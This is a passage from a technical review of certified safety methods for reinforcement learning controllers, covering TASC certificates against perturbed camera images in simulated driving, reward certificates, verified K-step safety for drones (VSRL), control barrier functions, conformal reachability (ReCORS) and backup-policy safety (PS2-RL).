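1. Compute a range for each number in the predicted state that covers every image the attacker could produce. Software for bounding neural networks, such as α,β-CROWN, can do this.
2. List every action the second network could take for a predicted state within those ranges.
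3. Simulate each action from the true state, and check whether the next true state is safe.
4. Repeat from each new state until the chosen number of steps, the horizon.
5. If every state is safe, raise ε and start again. Stop when an unsafe state appears.

The largest ε that passes is the certified budget for that starting state.

For example, consider a car 16 meters behind another. Its policy slows down if the predicted gap is under 12 meters, speeds up if it is over 20, and otherwise keeps its speed. Slowing down adds 3 meters to the true gap, speeding up removes 6, and keeping speed leaves it the same. A gap under 5 meters is unsafe. Suppose that at ε = 1/255 the attacker can shift the predicted gap by up to 5 meters. The first prediction can then be anywhere from 11 to 21 meters, so all three actions are possible. The tree below shows the possible true gaps over two steps.

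```
16 m
├── slow down → 19 m
│   ├── keep speed → 19 m
│   └── speed up → 13 m
├── keep speed → 16 m
│   ├── slow down → 19 m
│   ├── keep speed → 16 m
│   └── speed up → 10 m
└── speed up → 10 m
    ├── slow down → 13 m
    └── keep speed → 10 m
```

The gap never falls below 10 meters, so TASC certifies 1/255 for two steps. The attacker can change the action at the first step but can't cause a crash, so a certificate that required unchanged actions would have failed. Suppose that at 2/255 the prediction can be off by 11 meters. When the true gap is 10 meters, the prediction may be 21 meters, and the policy may speed up again. The gap then drops to 4 meters, and certification stops.

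### Soundness and completeness

TASC is sound because its tree contains every state an attacker can bring about. The tree begins with the starting state. For each state in the tree, TASC's list includes every action that the attacker's perturbations can cause. Since the dynamics are deterministic, each action leads to exactly one next state, which TASC adds to the tree. This holds however the attacker chooses perturbations, so the certificate covers attackers who plan several steps ahead, a kind of attacker that Wu and Vorobeychik's Atari tests did not include.

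Conversely, TASC is complete if it certifies every budget at which the policy is safe. This holds when the list of actions is exact and the search runs to the end, because the attacker then has a perturbation that causes each action along every branch. If the bounds are loose, the list may contain an action that no image can cause, and a crash that follows from it is a false alarm. TASC then reports a smaller budget than the policy can withstand, but never a larger one.

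CROP's slower method builds a similar tree, but it gets its list of actions by sampling noise, so its guarantee is probabilistic and applies to a smoothed policy.

### The driving experiments

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik tested TASC in three simulated driving scenarios, with horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps. They compared five training methods, with training budgets from 1/255 to 3/255. Because the policy has two parts, adversarial training can aim to keep the predicted state accurate, the chosen action good, or both. A hybrid method combined high nominal reward with better certified safety. Predictions of the true state also remained accurate under adversarial training. The paper compares the methods in a chart without a table of scores, so the size of the improvement is hard to state exactly.

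At a horizon of 10, TASC explored less than 0.0001 of the full tree, but Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik also capped the search at 500 nodes. They don't state how many actions the car had. The driving simulator highway-env has five by default, according to Farama, which hosts its documentation. With five actions, a ten-step tree has about 12.2 million nodes, so the cap alone would limit any search, efficient or not, to about 0.00004 of the tree.

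The share of searches that finished before reaching the cap would be more informative. If an attacker could cause just two different actions at every step, the ten-step tree would have 2,047 nodes, about four times the cap. A search that finishes within 500 nodes therefore shows that the attacker could not change the action at several steps. A search that reaches the cap with branches left to explore can't support a certificate, because one of those branches may lead to a crash.

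### What the certificate assumes

TASC's guarantee depends on several conditions that are easier to meet in a simulator than on a road. The dynamics must be deterministic, so other drivers have to respond exactly as the simulator predicts. TASC must be given the true starting state, and each certificate covers only that state. It also needs a simulator that can produce the camera image for any state it reaches, and training g requires true states. The car must get its position from a source the attacker can't alter, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can falsify both the car's satellite positioning and its camera.

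These conditions make TASC a test to run before deployment. Lütjens and colleagues designed a defense for a running agent. It starts from the possibly altered observation, computes the lowest Q-value each action could have within the budget, and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. It doesn't need a known starting state, but it protects only the network's estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. Fan Wu and colleagues could use it only in CartPole and Highway, because its bounds don't work for inputs as large as Atari screens.

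### Certified budgets and tested budgets

A certified budget of 1/255 is not directly comparable to the 25/255 at which BCL's Pong agents still won nearly every point. A policy's true breaking point is the smallest budget at which some perturbation causes the failure in question. It is at least the certified budget and at most the smallest budget at which a known attack succeeds. Even if every known attack fails at 25/255, the breaking point may be lower.

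A perturbation of about 13/255 can change the toy Pong policy's move. One tester using interval bounds could report 6/255, and another could report 15/255 after random noise failed to change the move.

TASC's certificate rules out any crash within a fixed number of steps from one starting state, while BCL's score is an average over 20 full games. Comparing the two training methods would require attacking and certifying the same agents on the same task.

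### Newer certificates

Most later work on smoothed policies still certifies reward. ReCePS, the method in *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2024), bounds expected reward directly and covers more kinds of perturbation than CROP, including attacks that can change only a limited number of input values.

Li and colleagues extended ReCePS in 2026 to agents that should avoid bad outcomes even at some cost in average reward. In place of expected reward, they bound

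(1/β) · log E[exp(βX)],

where X is the total reward and β is a negative number that sets how strongly bad outcomes count. A policy that always earns 50 has a value of 50 for any β. A policy that earns 100 half the time and 0 otherwise has the same expected reward, but with β = −0.05 its value is only 13.7.

This brings reward certificates closer to safety, because the bound limits how often very bad games can happen. If an agent has a certified value of 40 at β = −0.05, the chance that it earns 0 or less is at most exp(−0.05 × 40), or 13.5%. A certified expected reward of 40, in a game with a maximum of 100 points, allows that chance to be as high as 60%. TASC rules out crashes within its horizon, which neither of these bounds does. Li and colleagues also give the attacker one budget for the whole game, while TASC gives it a new one at every step.

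In Li and colleagues' experiments, training agents to avoid risk generally raised the certified bounds, especially at larger attack budgets, but too much risk aversion lowered them because the agents became overly cautious. The researchers believe they are the first to improve certificates for reinforcement learning policies rather than just compute them. That may be true of bounds on total reward, but Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik had already used adversarial training in 2022 to improve certified safety.

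Other recent work addresses TASC's assumption that the simulator is exactly right. In *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, Wang, Wu and Singh (2026) train a neural network to serve as a proof that a controller is safe and stable, and the proof still holds if the system's real dynamics differ from the model by a bounded amount. A car with a tampered camera on an icy road would need this protection as well as TASC's, which covers changes to the controller's observations.

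## Proofs that a controller stays out of unsafe states

TASC checks one starting state at a time and assumes that an attacker is altering the camera image. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, removed the attacker and extended the proof to a whole region of starting states. For a drone, the region might be a strip of positions one meter wide, with small ranges for tilt and speed. The drone is in an unsafe state if it hits an obstacle, drops too low or tilts by more than 60 degrees. Their method, verified safe reinforcement learning (VSRL), trains a controller and proves that it avoids all unsafe states for K steps from anywhere in the region, where K is the verified horizon.

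As its model of how the drone moves, VSRL assumes a known neural network F that computes the next state from the current state and the controller's action:

s′ = F(s, π(s)).

Connecting K copies of the controller π and the model F gives one deep network that turns a starting state into the state K steps later. Bounding software like that used in TASC can compute a range for each output of this network. If the ranges include no unsafe states at any step up to K, the controller is safe for K steps.

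### Proofs for K steps and proofs for all time

Most earlier work aimed for a stronger property, forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant if the system never leaves it once inside. Suppose a car is s meters from the center of its lane, and its controller steers back toward the center:

s′ = s + 0.1a, with a = −s.

Each step multiplies s by 0.9. A car that starts within 1 meter of the center is within 0.9 meters after one step, so it is still within 1 meter. The same argument applies to every later step, so checking one step proves that the car always stays safe.

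For more complicated systems, researchers look for a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual condition, which amounts to

(rate of change of h) + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The condition lets h fall while the system is far from the edge, but not once it gets there. For the car, h = 1 − s² works. If s changes at the rate −s, h changes at the rate 2s², which is never negative. A Lyapunov function proves stability in a similar way. Here s² shrinks by 19% at every step, so the car settles at the center.

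Finding h for a drone among obstacles is much harder, so some researchers train a neural network to serve as h and then check the condition at every state. Vorobeychik worked on this check with Hongchao Zhang, Junlin Wu and Andrew Clark in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023). A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so an h built from these units consists of flat pieces joined at creases. h has no gradient at the creases, but an exact check has to cover them as well as the pieces.

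Wu and colleagues chose K-step proofs because forward invariance had been extremely difficult to use on any but the simplest systems. They acknowledge that their guarantee is clearly weaker, since it doesn't cover anything after step K. It would extend to all time if every state reachable at step K were inside the starting region, because the same proof would then apply again. A drone flying to a distant goal doesn't return to its starting region, so its proof covers only the first K steps.

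### Why long horizons are hard

Simple bounds also fail quickly in the lane example. Suppose s starts between −1 and 1. Interval bounds put a in the same range, and so put s + 0.1a between −1.1 and 1.1. As in the toy Pong network, the upper limit combines values that never occur together, here s = 1 and a = 1. Each step multiplies the width of the true range by 0.9 and the width of the computed range by 1.1.

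After 50 steps the car is within about 5 millimeters of the center, but the interval extends 117 meters to either side. If the lane ends 2 meters from the center, interval bounds can prove safety for only seven steps.

Wu and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, which tracks how each quantity depends on the starting state. It stores a as −s rather than as a range, so adding 0.1a to s gives exactly 0.9s and the false growth disappears.

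A ReLU unit is harder to bound because its output is not a straight line. If its input z can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the software bounds the output from above by the line (z + 1)/2 and from below by a line αz. It adjusts the slope α, between 0 and 1, to make the final bounds as tight as possible. Some error remains, since at z = 0 the upper line gives 0.5 and the true output is 0.

The software can remove this error by treating positive and negative z as separate cases, because the unit is a straight line in each. The β in the software's name refers to the multipliers that bring these case conditions into the bounds. However, each split can double the number of cases. The model of the two-dimensional drone has 12 ReLU units, so 50 steps involve 600 of them, plus the controller's own, and the software can't split them all.

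### Training a controller that is easy to verify

Training can tighten the bounds because they depend on the controller's weights. VSRL's loss combines the ordinary reward, a penalty for violations in simulated runs, and a penalty based on the computed reachable set. The last penalty can be positive even if no simulated run is unsafe, since the bounds may overlap an obstacle that the drone never touches. Reducing this penalty favors controllers that the software can prove safe.

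VSRL begins with a controller trained by another safe-learning method. Like BCL, it then uses a curriculum, but it raises K instead of the attack budget. Longer horizons are harder because a proof for 30 steps must also cover steps 1 to 29, and a controller that learns to avoid an obstacle at step 30 may start hitting another at step 12. VSRL therefore stores the parts of the starting region that led to a violation or near-violation at any step so far, and keeps training on them.

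Computing bounds for all K steps at once would need too much graphics memory, so VSRL works in segments. For example, it might compute the ranges at step 10, use them as the starting region for steps 11 to 20, and so on. It updates the weights using only the last segment, so memory use doesn't grow with K. In the lane-following task, 20 rounds of training on one part of the starting region took 24.8 seconds at a horizon of 20 steps, compared with 185.5 seconds without segments. At a horizon of five steps, the two times were almost the same.

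Using segments makes the bounds less precise, because at each join VSRL replaces the set of reachable states with a box around it. Suppose the dynamics rotate a square set of states by 45 degrees in every segment. The true set never grows, but the box becomes 1.41 times wider at each join, so after ten joins it is 32 times wider. Wu and colleagues expect the bounds to remain tight because training keeps shrinking them.

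After the curriculum, VSRL checks the entire starting region for all K steps, dividing it into smaller boxes where the bounds are too loose. It then groups the remaining unproved boxes by the kind of violation, such as a possible collision with a particular obstacle. For each group, it trains a separate copy of the controller and checks again, repeating until every box has a controller with a proof. In use, the drone looks up the controller for its starting state and keeps it for the whole flight. Nothing guarantees that this process will end, though training and checking did finish in all five experiments.

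This last stage mattered most for the three-dimensional drone, where one controller was provably safe on 74.7% of the starting region and additional controllers covered the rest. In the vehicle-avoidance task, one controller covered 99.0%.

### Verified horizons in five tasks

Wu and colleagues tested VSRL on a car following a lane, a vehicle avoiding five moving obstacles, and three drone tasks with five obstacles each. They compared it with six existing methods for safe reinforcement learning. The table shows the longest horizon for which each method had a proof covering the whole starting region. The rewards are averages over 10 full episodes.

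| Task | State variables | VSRL horizon | Longest baseline horizon | VSRL reward | Reward of that baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 (MBPPO) | 214 | 382 |
| Vehicle avoidance | 4 | 50 | 13 (CAP) | 401 | 393 |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 (RESPO) | 401 | 339 |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 (CAP) | 364 | 362 |
| 3D drone, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 (CAP) | 122 | 141 |

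The horizons are short in real time. A drone step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps are one second of flight and 15 steps are 0.3 seconds. The number of state variables probably limits the 3D result, because halving a box along every variable produces 8 smaller boxes for lane following but 4,096 for the 3D drone.

VSRL sacrificed a lot of reward in lane following, where it earned 214 of a possible 500 points, compared with 383 for RESPO. The reward falls as the car gets farther from the lane's center or from its target speed. A car driving below its target speed would lose points but would also be easier to verify, because it moves less between steps.

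### Why the baselines' horizons were so short

The baselines' designers did not train them to be verifiable, so a baseline may stay safe for longer than its verified horizon. In the 2D task with fixed obstacles, the baseline PPO-PID had no safety proof over 50 steps for any part of the starting region, but it stayed safe for those 50 steps from 99.3% of the starting states that Wu and colleagues sampled.

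The requirement to cover the whole starting region also exaggerates the difference. In lane following, RESPO had proofs for 99.8% of the region at 80 steps, but its horizon is listed as 7 because a small part failed at the eighth step. VSRL's tenfold advantage in this task therefore comes from the last 0.2%.

VSRL still leads in a fairer comparison, between single controllers at the same horizon. For the 2D drone with fixed obstacles, its single controller was provably safe on 97.6% of the region, compared with 60.4% for RESPO. For the 3D drone, VSRL's was provably safe on 74.7%, compared with 41.1% for MBPPO. Even the safest baseline in the 3D task actually violated a constraint during a full episode from nearly 12% of the sampled starting states.

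VSRL's safety record over full episodes also comes from sampling. Wu and colleagues ran the controller from 10 million starting states for 500 steps each and found no violations. If the samples are independent, this gives 95% confidence that less than 0.00003% of the starting region leads to a violation. A small set of unsafe starting states could still exist, because the proof rules out violations only for the first 15 to 80 steps. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) call a search for counterexamples "falsification" and class it as weaker than verification.

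### The model and the real system

VSRL's proofs apply to the network F, which only approximates the system's equations of motion. F is small, with two layers of 6 to 16 units depending on the task. If F predicts that a drone will pass 2 centimeters from an obstacle but is off by 3 centimeters, the real drone may crash even though the proof is correct.

A known limit on the error would solve this. Suppose the model in the lane example is wrong by at most 1 centimeter per step. The car's largest possible distance from the center then shrinks toward 10 centimeters instead of zero, because at that distance the 10% correction cancels the error. The car is still provably safe in a lane that extends 2 meters to either side. The Lyapunov-barrier certificates of Wang, Wu and Singh include such a limit, but VSRL does not.

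### Unknown dynamics

When nobody knows the true dynamics, the error limit has to come from data. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros, Junlin Wu and Vorobeychik, 2026) presents ReCORS, which measures the error statistically. ReCORS learns a model from recorded runs, giving extra weight to variables that affect safety. For a cart balancing a pole, the weighting makes an error in the pole's angle count about 18 times as much as an equal error in the cart's position, because the angle has much tighter limits.

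It then checks a finished controller as follows.

1. Run the controller 1,000 times in the true environment and record how far each run departs from the model's prediction.
2. Find an error limit that a new run will stay within with 90% probability.
3. Predict the path from each of 2,000 new starting states, and draw a band of that width around it.
4. Count the bands that avoid every unsafe state.

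The second step is called conformal prediction. In one version, Ma and colleagues set the limit at the 811th smallest error among 900 of the runs. If a new run comes from the same distribution as these 900, its error is equally likely to fall at any of the 901 possible ranks. The chance that the new error is within the limit is therefore at least 811/901, or just over 90%. This holds even if the environment is random or the model is poor, though a poor model makes the band wider.

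Ma and colleagues turn the count into a lower bound on the probability that a run is safe:

(v − √(log(2/δ)/2N)) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ).

Here v is the share of bands that avoid unsafe states, N is 2,000, α is the 10% chance that a run leaves its band, and δ is the 5% allowance for an unlucky sample of starting states. With these settings, the highest result any controller can get is 0.970 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 83%, when every band is safe.

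The formula also assumes that the 90% probability holds separately for every starting state. Standard conformal prediction guarantees it only on average across starting states, so some may have much larger errors than others. Replacing v(1 − α) with v − α avoids this assumption. This hardly changes the bound when nearly all bands are safe, but lowers it by about 4 percentage points when 60% are safe.

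Counting violations can give a stronger guarantee for a finished controller. If all 1,000 recorded runs are safe, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that the probability of a safe run is at least 99.7%. The bands are more useful during training because they show how close a run could come to an unsafe state, which gives the algorithm something to improve before any violation happens. ReCORS trains the controller to earn reward while keeping the bands narrow and away from unsafe states, and it lengthens the horizon gradually, as VSRL does.

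Ma and colleagues tested ReCORS in seven settings, including a navigation task with 72 observed variables. In the pole-balancing task, no baseline had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while ReCORS's guarantee stayed high for at least 50. In the drone tasks, the guarantees of RESPO and another baseline, CRPO, lasted about as long as ReCORS's, but only because their drones stayed in place and earned almost no reward. In other tasks, some baselines earned more reward than ReCORS but were much less safe.

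Unlike VSRL, ReCORS provides a guarantee about the true environment, but it doesn't cover every starting state as VSRL does. The guarantee holds only if future runs start from the same distribution as the recorded ones and the environment doesn't change. ReCORS also assumes that the controller observes the state perfectly, so it doesn't cover the tampered images that TASC was designed for.

### Safety with no time limit

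Yun and colleagues keep the assumption of known dynamics but remove the time limit. Their method, PS2-RL, ensures that the system can always still avoid unsafe states. For example, a car driving toward a wall at 10 meters per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 meters per second every second, needs 10 meters to stop. At 20 meters from the wall it may still speed up a little, but at 10 meters it must brake. If the car always keeps enough room to stop, it never hits the wall.

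PS2-RL starts with a small set of states near a balanced position, where a Lyapunov function proves that a simple controller can keep the system forever. It then trains a backup policy, the equivalent of braking, to reach that set quickly without passing through unsafe states. Every state from which the backup succeeds within a fixed time belongs to a larger forward-invariant set. While the main policy runs, an added layer replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that keeps the backup available. This avoids having to find a barrier function for the whole system.

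Yun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone with ten state variables. The drone had to follow a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 meters while staying below a ceiling at 3 meters. It stayed below the ceiling in all 10,000 test episodes, with a typical position error of 0.59 meters. With a hand-designed backup policy, the drone was equally safe, but the error rose to 1.34 meters because a weaker backup forces the drone to be more cautious. When Yun and colleagues removed the added layer, no episode was safe.

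The ceiling is a simpler constraint than VSRL's five obstacles, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. PS2-RL also must recalculate the escape route at every step, which takes about 0.6 milliseconds for this drone, while VSRL only runs the chosen controller. PS2-RL's guarantee has no time limit, but it still depends on the model's accuracy. A drone whose motors respond more slowly than the model predicts could begin its escape too late and hit the ceiling.
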